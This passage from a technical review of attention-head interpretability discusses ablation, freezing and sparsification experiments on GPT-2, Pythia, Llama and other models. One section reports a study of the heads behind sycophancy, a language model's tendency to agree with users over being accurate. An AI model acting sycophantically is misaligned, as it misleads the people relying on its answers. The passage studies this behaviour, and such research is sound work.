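Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, tested copying on a task where performance could fall further. Each prompt contains 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat. The model can predict the repeat only by copying, so Wang measured how much lower its prediction error was on the second block than on the first. GPT-2 small's error fell from 12.61 nats on the first block to 0.21 on the second, a gain of 12.40.

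Wang chose groups of heads from the weights alone, by measuring whether one head writes in the directions that another head reads. If $W$ is the matrix through which the first head writes and $R$ is the matrix through which the second reads, their coupling is

$$C = \frac{\lVert RW\rVert_F}{\lVert R\rVert_F\,\lVert W\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If each side uses only one direction, $C$ is the absolute cosine of the angle between the two. Wang linked the pairs with exceptionally high coupling and used a standard clustering method to divide the heads into communities. One community in each model contained most or all of the five heads with the clearest induction pattern in their attention.

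The next table shows how much of the copying gain disappeared when Wang replaced heads with their average outputs. The controls are medians over five random sets.

| Model | Heads in community | Five induction heads | Community without them | Whole community | Control from same layers | Control from outside community |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 of 144 | 60.8% | 72.9% | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
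| GPT-2 medium | 47 of 384 | 4.7% | 75.4% | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 3.6% | 102.0% | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 32 of 144 | 63.7% | 100.5% | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
| Pythia 160M | 25 of 144 | 60.0% | 92.1% | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 41.3% | 96.9% | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

Values above 100% mean that the model predicted the repeated block worse than the first one.

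The five heads with the clearest attention patterns account for between 3.6% and 63.7% of the gain. These heads can be misleading, most clearly in GPT-2 medium, where removing them hardly affects copying but removing the 42 other heads in their community reduces it by three quarters. The whole community is 12% of the model's heads, and removing random sets of the same size has almost no effect. This is good evidence for a real computation spread over many heads.

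In GPT-2 small, the five induction heads account for 60.8% and the rest of the community for 72.9%, which adds up to more than 100%. The two losses probably overlap because copying takes two steps. Earlier heads mark each token with the token before it, and induction heads use these marks to find the place to copy from, so breaking either step stops the copying.

Within one of these steps, however, removing heads together can destroy more of the gain than their separate effects add up to. The main head for marking previous tokens accounts for only 1.9% of the gain when Wang removes it alone, and 24 other members of the community account for 13.5%, but removing all 25 destroys 72.9%. Some of the 24 probably take over when the main head is missing, as the backup name-movers do.

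The five induction heads in GPT-2 small are jointly responsible for much of the copying in Wang's experiment, but none of them is among the five heads that Huang's single ablations ranked highest for copying. Four of Huang's heads are in the first two layers, whereas the induction heads are in layers 5 to 7, counting from zero. Self-repair may not be the only reason for this mismatch, because the experiments used different prompts and Huang set heads to zero while Wang used averages.

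### When a list is too long to explain anything

In Pythia 2.8B, the community contains 443 heads, or 43% of the model's heads. Removing them destroys 97.1% of the copying gain, but removing the control heads from the same layers destroys 90.5%. That control is badly contaminated because it includes 222 community heads. In 17 layers, more than half of the heads belong to the community, so Wang could not find enough heads outside it. Removing the same number of heads entirely from outside the community destroys only 2.9% of the gain, although this control could not match the community's distribution over layers.

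The community therefore probably contains heads that are necessary for copying, but the experiment can't show that all 443 take part, because removing about half of them along with 221 heads from outside the community does nearly the same damage. Wang defined the community from the weights and did not look for the smallest set of heads whose removal would stop the copying, so a much shorter list might exist.

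A list this long contains little information about the mechanism. Specifying 443 of 1,024 heads takes about 1,000 bits, almost as many as recording an arbitrary yes or no for every head, while specifying five takes about 43 bits. A large set is also likely to include important heads by chance. The Pythia community contains four of the model's five clearest induction heads, but a random set of 443 would contain at least four of them about one time in nine. The community of 30 in GPT-2 small contains all five of that model's clearest induction heads, which would happen by chance about once in 3,400 draws. Both results were somewhat more likely than these odds, because Wang selected the community with the most induction heads.

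A long list of heads can still be useful. Gao and Gao's roughly ninety lookup heads all do the same job, so one sentence can describe them. Nobody has given a similar description of the 443 heads in Pythia, so that list shows roughly where copying happens but not how it works.

### Sycophancy and the limits of the top ten

Copying random tokens is a simple task with a known solution. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, instead looked for heads behind sycophancy, the tendency to favor agreeing with users over being accurate. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-it to adopt one of three personas, which agreed out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. They then removed heads and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed.

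The researchers tested 96 heads in six layers. Removing any one of 26 of these heads changed the warm persona's output at least one and a half times as much as it changed the other two personas' outputs. No head was selective for either of those two personas. They also measured attention entropy and five other properties of each head. The head whose effect was most specific to sycophancy did not stand out on any of these measurements. A head with one of the largest changes in attention had almost no effect on the output.

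Removing the ten most important heads together had 1.6% to 4.4% of the effect attributed to a full layer, depending on the persona. Jain and colleagues conclude that the computation is distributed. The percentages are weak evidence for that, because disabling a full layer also disrupts grammar, topic and everything else the layer handles. Ten heads could produce most of the sycophancy and still account for a small share of the total effect of disabling a layer. Heads in untested layers could also matter.

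The group removals by Jain and colleagues are also hard to interpret because removing heads together can have less effect than removing them separately. For the warm persona, the separate effects of removing the six highest-priority heads add up to 0.032 nats, but removing all six together has an effect of only 0.006. Jain and colleagues attribute this to the heads compensating for each other, but backup heads usually produce the reverse, with small single effects and a large joint effect. In one pair, the single effects add up to 0.019 and the joint effect is 0.004, so removing at least one of the heads alone has more than twice the effect of removing both. That would make sense if the heads' contributions partly cancel, as in the two-head lookup.

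The KL divergence, which measures the distance between two sets of probabilities, also complicates the comparison of joint and single effects. For small changes, it grows roughly with the square of the change, so two heads that change the output equally in the same direction would have a joint effect about twice the sum of their single effects, even if neither influenced the other. The researchers describe a pair with a ratio of 1.74 as working in synergy, but two heads whose changes simply add could produce the same ratio.

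### The strongest case for a few heads

*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for localisation. In Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, setting as few as five heads to zero lowered performance on a target task by up to 60%, while mostly preserving performance on unrelated tasks. The target tasks were mathematics, writing code, rhyming and swearing.

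The obvious way to find such heads is to remove each one in turn, keep the worst loss, and repeat. With 1,152 heads, finding five would take about 5,760 evaluations. Bair and colleagues instead remove many random groups and work out which heads best explain the losses. Let $y$ hold the model's score after each of $M$ removals, and let $\Phi$ be a table with a 1 wherever a removal included a particular head. They estimate the effects $x$ of the individual heads by solving

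$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x\ \frac{1}{2M}\lVert y - (\beta_0 + \Phi x)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert x\rVert_1 .$$

The first term rewards effects that predict the scores, starting from a baseline $\beta_0$. The second term penalises the total size of the effects, which pushes most of them to zero. If only a few heads matter and their effects roughly add up, this method needs far fewer evaluations than there are heads. Bair and colleagues report results comparable to the step-by-step search with up to 50 times fewer evaluations.

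Both assumptions favour short lists of heads. If ninety heads each had a small effect, the penalty could drop many of them from the list, and the method returns however many heads the researcher asks for. Self-repair breaks the assumption that effects add up. In the earlier example, removing the backup head has no effect if the main head is present and an effect of 2 if it is missing. If each trial removed a random tenth of the heads, the backup's average effect would be only 0.2, so the method could easily miss it.

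These objections don't explain the losses, which were measured by removing the chosen heads. The heads also matter for questions that weren't used to find them. Bair and colleagues chose mathematics heads with 100 word problems, and removing the top five also lowered performance on a separate set of arithmetic questions. Setting heads to zero may exaggerate the losses, but if it damaged the model generally, performance on the unrelated tasks should have fallen too.

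The researchers' results support the view that a small set of heads is necessary for a task but not sufficient, because much of the computation happens elsewhere. When they kept the task's heads and removed most of the others, the model performed poorly. They also found universal heads, whose removal damages many abilities at once.

Li and Subramani seem to contradict even this limited claim. For each of six tasks, they listed heads and feed-forward layers, then compared how much accuracy fell when they removed the components on that task's list and when they removed those on the other tasks' lists. Removing the task's own components lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more, or 5.4 points more when they used a different method to score components. The scoring method affected the lists more than the task did. With the first method, the lists for two different tasks had an average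 overlap of 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. Lists from the two methods for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23.

The two studies are compatible if a few specialised heads exist among many general-purpose components. Five specialised heads could easily go unnoticed in Li and Subramani's lists, which are long and include many feed-forward layers. Their one clear exception, addition, also agrees with Bair and colleagues' main example. Removing the components found only on the addition list reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks. Arithmetic may be easier to localise than most abilities.

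### Scale and architecture

Researchers disagree about whether larger models rely on smaller groups of heads. Bair and colleagues find that abilities tend to be more localised in larger models. A floor effect could explain part of this, because a small model that solves few mathematics problems has little performance to lose.

Wang's results for copying show the opposite. As GPT-2 grows from small to large, the share of copying that depends on the five clearest induction heads falls from 60.8% to 3.6%. In the Pythia family, it falls from 60.0% to 41.3%. But five heads are 3.5% of the heads in GPT-2 small and only 0.7% in GPT-2 large, so the comparison is biased toward finding less dependence in the larger model. A fairer test would remove the same fraction of heads from each model, or find the smallest set whose removal stops the copying.

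Xu found between three and eleven strong induction heads in models from 124 million to about a billion parameters, and the number doesn't rise steadily with size. The three models with about a billion parameters also differ from each other. In OLMo 1B, removing two heads does as much damage as removing any larger group of induction heads that Xu tried, even groups that included heads with a much weaker induction pattern. It takes four heads in OLMoE, and up to eleven in Pythia 1B before copying stops completely. Size can't explain these differences, but architecture and training data both could. The exact counts are uncertain because accuracy was very low before any heads were removed.

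GPT-2 small and GPT-Neo 125M are nearly the same size, and both have 144 heads. Removing 30 random heads from outside the community destroys 2.4% of the copying gain in GPT-2 small, while removing 32 destroys 63.5% in GPT-Neo. Wang suggests that GPT-Neo is fragile because a single dimension holds 43% of the variation in its residual stream, and treats the model as a caution rather than as evidence for a circuit. A test that separates important heads from unimportant ones in one model can therefore fail in another of similar size.

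## Flattening, freezing or sharpening the attention weights

Removing a head takes away both its weighting of positions and the content it copies from them. Researchers can separate these two effects by keeping the head and changing only its attention weights. They can flatten the weights so that every position gets an equal share, freeze them at values that are the same for every input, or sharpen them until only a few links between positions remain.

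### What freezing removes

Suppose a researcher replaces each attention weight $A_j$ with a fixed weight $\bar{A}_j$ but still computes the value vectors from the current input. The head's output then loses

$$W_O \sum_j (A_j - \bar{A}_j)\, v_j .$$

If the model still performs its task with a head's attention weights flattened or frozen, the task doesn't require those weights to vary with the input. The head's output then depends on the input only through the value vectors, so the value pathway carries the head's share of the computation.

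Freezing attention weights at their average changes nothing for the bracket counter, whose weights never vary, but it ruins a head that looks up a name. Suppose a text has two positions, and the name is equally likely to be in either. The head gives the name 0.9 of its attention wherever it is, so its weights average 0.5 and 0.5. This average looks completely diffuse, although the head is sharp on every text. A head frozen at these weights mixes the name equally with the other word.

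The inference is weaker when researchers freeze only some of the heads. The other heads can still select by content, and what they select may reach the frozen heads through the value vectors. Fixed weights can also select by position, so a head that always attends to the previous word works just as well when frozen.

### Training with random attention

Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Retrieves, MLP Memorizes*, trained standard transformers and two restricted versions from scratch. In one of these, Frozen-QK, the matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ keep their random initial values while all other parameters are trained. The attention weights still depend on the input, because the score between positions $i$ and $j$ is $x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_j$. Training can change the vectors $x_i$ and $x_j$, so the model can learn vectors that produce useful scores with the random matrices.

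In MixiT (short for Mixing Transformer), the attention weights themselves are random and stay the same for every input. Each position keeps its own value and adds small random multiples, some negative, of the other positions' values. Only MixiT tests whether a model can work without input-dependent weights.

| Task | Standard | Frozen-QK | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding ten-digit numbers (accuracy) | 98.6% | 100% | 100% |
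| Addition modulo 599 (accuracy) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Judging whether brackets balance (accuracy) | 95.8% | 97.4% | 96.2% |
| Sentiment of Yelp reviews (accuracy) | 90.6% | 90.9% | 92.6% |
| Predicting Wikipedia text (log perplexity, lower is better) | 2.78 | 3.07 | 3.73 |
| Predicting educational web text (log perplexity, lower is better) | 3.05 | 3.16 | 4.08 |

MixiT matches the standard model on the first four tasks. None of them requires the model to search for a position that changes with the content. The digits to be added together are always in the same places, and the model judges brackets and sentiment from the whole text. MixiT adds correctly even though its attention maps are random numbers that contain no information about addition.

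Fixed random attention works better on some tasks when the model has more heads. When Dong and colleagues increased the number of heads in MixiT from 16 to 256 without making the model wider, accuracy rose from 34.7% to 91.9% on ten-digit addition and from 81.7% to 91.8% on brackets. Each head has its own random pattern, and they suggest that the feed-forward layers benefit from having more patterns to choose from. Extra heads did not help with sentiment, where a rough average of the words may be enough. The two-head lookup uses fixed patterns in another way, combining heads with weights (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) to read a single position exactly.

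MixiT does much worse at retrieval, where the model reads a list of paired symbols, followed by the first symbol of one pair, and has to output its partner. MixiT struggled once the lists could contain 20 pairs or more. Because its attention weights are fixed, the last position mixes information from the list in the same proportions whichever pair is being tested, so the mixture has to preserve every pair. As the list grows, one vector probably can't hold them all.

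Frozen-QK solved the task for shorter lists but did worse when the lists could contain 40 pairs, while the standard model solved it at every length tested. Frozen-QK still learned to use induction heads, so random query and key matrices don't prevent a model from learning to attend selectively.

Predicting text also requires input-dependent attention weights. If the table uses natural logarithms, as is usual, MixiT's perplexity on web text is 2.8 times the standard model's, while Frozen-QK's is only 1.1 times the standard model's.

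Memorising random facts depends much less on trained attention weights. Dong and colleagues gave small two-layer models 262,144 arbitrary associations to learn. The standard model learned them all, Frozen-QK learned 69% and MixiT learned 67%. The last two scores are close, so making the attention weights depend on the input adds little here unless the query and key matrices are also trained. A model with frozen feed-forward layers learned only 19%, but freezing them also halved the number of trainable weights.

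These experiments show where input-dependent attention weights are hard to replace, at least in models with no more than 12 layers. They also show that value vectors and feed-forward layers can perform addition when the attention weights are fixed, as they did in Zhong and colleagues' constant-attention model. They don't show that a standard transformer adds this way when it learns its attention weights.

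### Freezing a model after training

To find out what an existing model relies on, researchers have to change its attention without retraining it. In an early example, *Interpreting and improving natural-language processing (in machines)* (Toneva and Wehbe, 2019) made attention uniform in one layer of BERT at a time and tested the model on 13 kinds of sentence in which one word has to agree with another, such as a verb with its subject.

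Flattening the second layer raised accuracy from 85% to 93% when a prepositional phrase separated subject and verb, but lowered it from 79% to 72% for one kind of relative clause. Flattening layer 11 of 12 lowered accuracy by at most seven points on any kind of sentence. Only the first six layers and layer 11 were flattened on these sentences, one at a time. None of those seven layers had an attention pattern that was essential on its own, though the other 11 layers could still attend selectively in each test.

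Toneva and Wehbe also replaced the value matrices in the flattened layer with the identity matrix, which passes vectors through unchanged. This makes the result stronger where accuracy held up, because the model needed neither the layer's learned weights nor its learned values. Any drop in accuracy, however, could have come from either change.

Even when no useful pattern is lost, uniform weights can do damage by making a nearly inactive head write a large vector. The head in the earlier example gives 0.90 of its attention to an empty first token and writes (0.6, 0.4). With uniform weights over the same four positions, it writes (2.5, 5), which is nearly eight times as long. Each head's average pattern is a safer replacement because it keeps most of the attention on the empty token.

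Yang, Liu and Nie (2026), in *Beyond Head Importance*, used average patterns to study transformers that process video. They first ranked the 384 heads of each of four models by importance. In each of 3,000 trials per model, they replaced a random quarter of the heads with their average outputs, trained a new linear classifier on the model's video representations, and recorded how much accuracy fell. A head's importance is

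$$I(h) = \frac{1}{N_h} \sum_{n:\, h \in S_n} D(S_n),$$

where $S_n$ is the set removed in trial $n$, $D(S_n)$ is the loss of accuracy, and $N_h$ is the number of trials that included head $h$, about 750. Because many heads are missing in every trial, a backup head gets some credit that it would not get from single removals. But the score averages over hundreds of different groups, so it cannot predict what one particular group does together.

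V-JEPA, the model studied most closely, had to recognise ten kinds of action, such as throwing, folding and pouring. Removing the quarter of its heads ranked most important lowered accuracy by 34.3 percentage points, but removing the same number of local heads, chosen for attending to nearby parts of the image, lowered it by 43.6 points. On the same task, removing local heads also did more damage than removing the top-ranked ones in two of the other three models, and comparable damage in the third.

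Yang and colleagues explain this as a relay, in which local heads pass information a short distance in each layer, so that it crosses the whole image over successive layers. To test this, they kept either the more local or the less local half of the heads, slightly changed the vector at the centre of the image, and measured the response at the edges. The edges responded more strongly with the less local half in early layers and with the more local half in later layers.

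Part of the accuracy loss could have a simpler explanation. Local heads are most common in the middle layers, so removing them may nearly disable those layers. Yang and colleagues report no control that removes random heads from the same layers. That kind of control showed that the evidence for Pythia 2.8B's long list of copying heads was weak.

They then put the removed heads back with frozen attention. For each head, they averaged the attention weights over all videos and over all pairs of positions the same distance apart in space and time. The head applies the resulting kernel, a fixed pattern centred on each position, to value vectors from the current video.

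Fixed kernels recovered 56% of the lost accuracy (about 24 points) for the spatially local heads and 27% (about 9 points) for the top-ranked heads. They recovered the most, 75%, for the quarter of heads that attend to the nearest moments in time. The value pathway, combined with a fixed neighbourhood, can therefore supply much of what the local heads contribute.

The accuracy that kernels did not recover does not necessarily depend on input-dependent weights. A kernel uses the same pattern everywhere in the image, so it also loses patterns that differ between the centre and the edges but are the same for every video. Replacing each head's attention weights with its full average attention matrix would have preserved those patterns and distinguished the two explanations.

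Training a new classifier after each change makes recovery easier. The test shows that the representation still contains information about the action, but not that the original model's later stages could use it. It also covers only one model and one task. Local attention is not necessarily concentrated, because a head can spread its weights evenly over a neighbourhood. Yang and colleagues did not measure attention entropy, so their experiment supports a role for fixed patterns but does not show that diffuse heads in particular can work this way.

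### How far average attention goes in language models

A fixed spatial pattern suits images better than text, where the distance between related words varies. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, instead average attention by the tokens involved. For each head, they measured how much attention one token, such as "October", gives on average to another, such as "was". They call the resulting table a mean field. It predicts that the head's average contribution at token $s$ is

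$$\hat{z}_s = \sum_t P_{st}\, v(c_t),$$

where $P_{st}$ is the average attention from $s$ to $t$, $c_t$ is the average residual-stream vector of token $t$, and $v$ applies the head's value pathway. This leaves out any correlation between attention and values, such as a head's tendency to attend to "was" more when its vector contains something unusual.

Adler and colleagues started with the token codes and applied the formula layer by layer, along with the model's own feed-forward layers. After subtracting the average over all tokens, they measured the cosine similarity between the predictions and the actual average vectors of 1,000 common tokens. A perfect prediction would score 1.

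| Prediction | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2 2B | Qwen-3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean field | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Same average row of attention for every token | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| Each token run without any context | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.52 |

The mean-field prediction is accurate, but in GPT-2 a prediction that ignores context achieves most of that accuracy. Predictions for two Llama models were less accurate, which Adler and colleagues attribute mainly to applying the feed-forward layers to an average vector. Average vectors are also easy to predict because differences between individual texts cancel out, so predicting the average vector of "October" does not show that the model processes any particular sentence by averaging.

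To test this on actual texts, they replaced attention in Pythia models of three sizes, at 19 points during training. The replacement was the average attention between the tokens present in a text, rescaled to sum to one and ignoring token order. Up to about step 100, it changed prediction loss by only a few thousandths of a nat, although training had already reduced that loss by more than three nats.

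At this stage the models have hardly learned to attend selectively. A head's average attention to different tokens varies by a factor of about 1.5 at the start of training and more than 20 at the end. Early Pythia therefore has broad attention and can be described compactly. Attention gathers the words that are present, and learning takes place in the token codes, value vectors and feed-forward layers.

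The description soon stops working. The loss added by the replacement began to grow at around step 128, grew sharply as induction heads formed between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and kept growing afterwards. By the end of training, larger models predicted text better than smaller ones, but with the replacement their losses were similar. The larger models' advantage therefore seems to come from computation that depends on the particular text.

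The loss of input-dependent attention weights may not explain the whole drop in performance, because the replacement also swaps each value vector for its token's average, which removes anything earlier layers had added from the context. A mature model could perform worse because it has lost selective attention, because it has lost contextual values, or because it needs the two together. The replacement applied only to the 1,000 most common tokens, which make up 65% of positions, so replacing attention everywhere could reduce performance further.

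### Retraining a model to use few links

Sharpening attention works in the opposite direction. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, retrained existing models until nearly all links between positions were gone. A softmax can make an attention weight very small but never zero, so they added a gate to each link. With gates, a head's output is

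$$W_O \sum_j g_{ij} A_{ij} v_j, \qquad g_{ij} = 1 \text{ with probability } \sigma(q_i \cdot k_j), \text{ otherwise } 0,$$

where $\sigma$ converts the score into a probability. Training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the prediction loss at or below a chosen target. If the loss is below the target, the pressure to close gates increases, and if the loss rises above it, the pressure eases.

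| | GPT-2 small | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss before retraining | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss after retraining (reached within 0.01) | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Links still open | 0.22% | 0.44% |

On the 64-token texts used for GPT-2, 0.22% is at most nine links per head. The models lost little accuracy in predicting text, and OLMo kept most of its performance on standard benchmarks. In a preliminary test with a one-billion-parameter Llama model and longer texts, the sparse version found a hidden fact 91.9% of the time and the dense one 91.8%. Retrieval, at which MixiT failed with its fixed weights, can therefore still work with almost every link removed if the model can still choose which ones to keep.

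The fall to 0.22% exaggerates how much computation disappeared. An ordinary softmax gives every permitted link some weight, so the original model counts as fully connected even if most of its weights are negligible. Many of its larger weights may also have contributed little. In the later layers of GPT-2, much of the attention goes to the first token, while the sparse model sends almost none there from layer 5 onwards. The sparse model's gates let a head switch off without using that token as an attention sink.

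The reduction in circuit size is more informative. Draye and colleagues ranked heads by the effect of patching each one separately, then counted how many of the highest-ranked heads they had to keep, with the rest frozen, to preserve 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. On a prompt that requires copying a string of letters, the original GPT-2 needed 61 heads and the sparse version needed nine. On the other tasks, which included indirect object and greater-than, sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links.

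Some of this difference may come from the search method. Backup heads rank low when patched alone, so the search may add many other heads before it reaches them. If retraining removed redundancy, the same search would produce a shorter list of heads even if both models used the same algorithm.

### Whether the sparse model reveals the original mechanism

A sparse counterpart of a diffuse model would be very useful if researchers could use the counterpart's mechanism to explain the original. Draye and colleagues' smallest example makes this look possible. They trained two four-layer transformers, with one head per layer, to add two-digit numbers. The ordinary model spread its attention over many positions. The model trained with a sparsity penalty first attended to the digits it had to add, and a later layer attended to the carry only when there was one. Both models gave the right sums in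 the examples shown.

The sparse model shows that a transformer of that size can add by processing digits and carries in this order. But the two models were trained separately, and the comparison doesn't show that the diffuse one does the same. Matching outputs wouldn't show it either, because two different methods of addition, such as the Clock and the Pizza, can give the same answers.

Retraining an existing model provides a closer comparison, because the sparse model starts from the original's weights. For GPT-2 on the indirect-object and greater-than tasks, 40–50% of the most important heads in the sparse model were also among the most important in the original. This overlap is hard to judge without knowing how many heads were counted as most important. Two random sets of 10 heads from GPT-2's 144 would overlap by about 7% on average, and two random sets of 60 by about 42%.

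The links match much less closely. Draye and colleagues compared the open links of each sparse head with the same number of the largest attention weights in the original head. Only 5–10% matched, against 2–5% for heads paired at random. They conclude that retraining keeps part of the original structure but also creates a new organisation, which they regard as the purpose of the method. GPT-2's retraining ran for 1.2 million steps, which left ample time for different routes to develop.

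The two models could still share a procedure despite the low overlap, because different links can carry the same information, especially if earlier layers have already copied it to several positions. To test this, researchers would have to intervene on both models. If the twin adds by computing a carry, they could look for the carry in the original's residual stream, patch it, and check whether the sum changes as predicted. They could also remove the original's copies of the heads that the twin relies on, and compare the damage with that from removing random heads in the same layers.

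In the video experiments, retraining clearly changed which heads a model relied on. Removing the lower-ranked half of V-JEPA's heads left accuracy largely unchanged, so the original model barely needed them. Yang and colleagues then kept only those heads and retrained the feed-forward layers without action labels. The model partly regained its ability to recognise actions and objects, now using information from the lower-ranked heads.

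Interventions without retraining have a different weakness, because they can push a model into states it never normally reaches. The flattened sink head writes a vector eight times its usual length, and later layers that have never received such a vector may fail even if they did not need the head's attention pattern. Success is therefore easier to interpret than failure, provided that the researcher does not refit the final classifier. After retraining, failure is often the more informative result. MixiT's failure at retrieval is informative because training could have compensated for the fixed weights and did not, whereas its success at addition does not show how any other transformer adds.

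## Describing attention with units other than heads

Researchers who remove, freeze or prune heads treat the head as the natural unit of an attention layer, which is convenient because each head has its own matrices and softmax. But training rewards only good predictions, so it doesn't particularly favor keeping each function inside one head. A model whose heads all look diffuse or hard to interpret could therefore have a mechanism that works well but spans several heads. Researchers who take this view have developed several ways to divide an attention layer into other units.

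### Attention superposition

The idea comes from research on feed-forward layers, where a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons by assigning each feature to a combination of neurons. In 2023, Jermyn, Olah and Henighan of Anthropic proposed that attention heads might work in a similar way. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain that one operation would then be spread over several heads, and one head would contribute to several operations. They also describe a toy case, built by Jermyn and others, in which five known operations share two heads.

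As a smaller example, suppose two heads attend to the same three words, head 1 with weights (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and head 2 with weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2). Each head's value pathway copies three kinds of information and multiplies each kind by a different number.

| Information copied | Multiplier in head 1 | Multiplier in head 2 | Combined weights on the three words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the word is a name | 1.5 | −0.5 | (0.8, 0, 0.2) |
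| Whether the word is plural | −0.5 | 1.5 | (0, 0.8, 0.2) |
| The word's topic | 0.5 | 0.5 | (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) |

For names, the sum is 1.5 (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) − 0.5 (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) = (0.8, 0, 0.2). The layer passes on whether the first word is a name but not whether the second word is, although both heads attend to the second word. The 0.2 on the third word is interference, which these two heads can't remove without giving the second word a nonzero weight. Neither head's attention map shows any of the three combined patterns. The two-head lookup described earlier works the same way for a single kind of information.

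Ordinary redundancy differs from superposition because each redundant head performs a whole operation. In the counting model with 16 heads, a good description of one working head roughly describes the others. Under superposition, describing one head doesn't describe any operation. If we remove head 2 from the example, the weights for names become (0.9, 0.3, 0.3), and the second word wrongly contributes to the result.

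### One head with three jobs

A single head can also do several jobs. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) presents a tool for examining a head's behaviour across a wide range of texts instead of on one task. One example is a head in an early layer of the language model Claude Haiku 3.5. Earlier work had found that this head helps the model judge the width of a line by attending from one line break to the previous one. On ordinary text, the head also attends from "776" back to "1" when the model splits the year 1776 into those two pieces, and it links the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability".

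Luger and colleagues checked whether these behaviours are separate by plotting the head's queries, keys and outputs along the directions in which they varied most. All three plots showed a separate cluster for each behaviour. The three behaviours covered most of the examples they looked at. Surprisingly, when they changed the year in an otherwise fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986.

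Listing this head as part of a line-breaking circuit is correct but describes only a third of what it does. The head's several jobs are not evidence of superposition, because a head outputs a vector with many dimensions and can write each job's result in a different direction for later layers to read separately. A neuron with several meanings outputs only a single number, so later layers need other neurons to work out which meaning applies. Luger and colleagues have not determined whether this head's jobs also involve other heads.

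Another of their heads has the opposite problem. It appears to do many jobs, but these may all be the same job. It picks out the right option in multiple-choice questions, the right label when classifying sentiment, and the relevant speaker in a dialogue. Its queries and keys form one continuous cloud. Features for "correct answer" and for other kinds of relevant content are almost perpendicular in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix maps them close together. The researchers' best guess is that in every case the head finds content the model has marked as relevant and copies it. They are not fully convinced, partly because they have no description precise enough to test on every example.

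A third head shows how a meaningful link can look arbitrary on an attention map. In 98% of 185 test sentences claiming that five listed cities were all in one country, the head attended from the country's name more to the one foreign city than to any of the others. The head was much harder to understand in ordinary text. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, it gave 0.87 of its attention from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. With the names of other African countries, the median weight was 0.27.

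As in the memory-lookup model, the attended position held information copied from elsewhere, which an attention map doesn't show. This head's attention was sharp in the example, so its map was misleading for a reason unrelated to entropy. A diffuse map can be misleading for the same reason. If earlier heads have copied a fact to twenty positions, a later head that retrieves it may spread its attention over all twenty.

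### Replacing a layer with thousands of small heads

If operations really do cut across heads, a researcher could try to separate them by training a larger layer in which each operation has room for its own head. He and colleagues did this with Low-Rank Sparse Attention, or Lorsa. They trained a replacement for each attention layer to produce the same output from the same input. Each small head in the replacement reads a single number from each position and writes in a single direction. For small head $h$ at position $i$,

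$$z_i^h = \sum_j A_{ij}^h\,(w_V^h \cdot x_j), \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{h \,\in\, \text{top } K} z_i^h\, w_O^h .$$

Here $w_V^h$ is the direction the small head reads and $w_O^h$ is the direction it writes. Only the $K$ small heads with the largest $z$ contribute at each position, and this set changes from position to position.

| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
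| Small heads per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Active at each position | 64 | 128 |
| Separate attention patterns per layer | 96 | 256 |
| Weights per layer, original and replacement | 2.25 million and 18 million | 64 million and 512 million |

The small heads are not fully independent. In Pythia, groups of 64 share query and key matrices, so all the heads in a group have the same attention map. He and colleagues needed this sharing to keep the replacement practical, because the fit became much worse when queries and keys had fewer dimensions than in the original model. In the search for compact mechanisms, splitting what a head copies into single directions worked reasonably well, but the rule for where to attend did not shrink in the same way.

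In tests of the design, the replacement left about 11% of the variation in the original layer's output unexplained. Part of this error may be systematic, because it correlated with the error of sparse autoencoders trained on the same layer. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each vector as the sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned list. The two methods therefore fail on some of the same material, which could contain mechanisms that don't fit into single directions or computation with no compact description.

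To test whether the small heads were interpretable, He and colleagues asked GPT-4o to explain a head from examples, and then to predict the head's behaviour on other text using only that explanation. Of 24 comparisons with sparse autoencoder features in Pythia, the small heads scored higher in six and the autoencoder features in three. The other 15 showed no clear difference.

Many of the small heads are narrower versions of known ones, such as an induction head that acts only on the word "you". Others work in combination. For the prompt "36 + 62 =", three small heads in Llama bring information about 36 to the final position. One responds to first numbers between 27 and 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions, and three more small heads identify 62 in the same way. This describes how the layer could move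 the numbers, but the description is a set of overlapping rules of thumb, much less tidy than the Clock or the Pizza.

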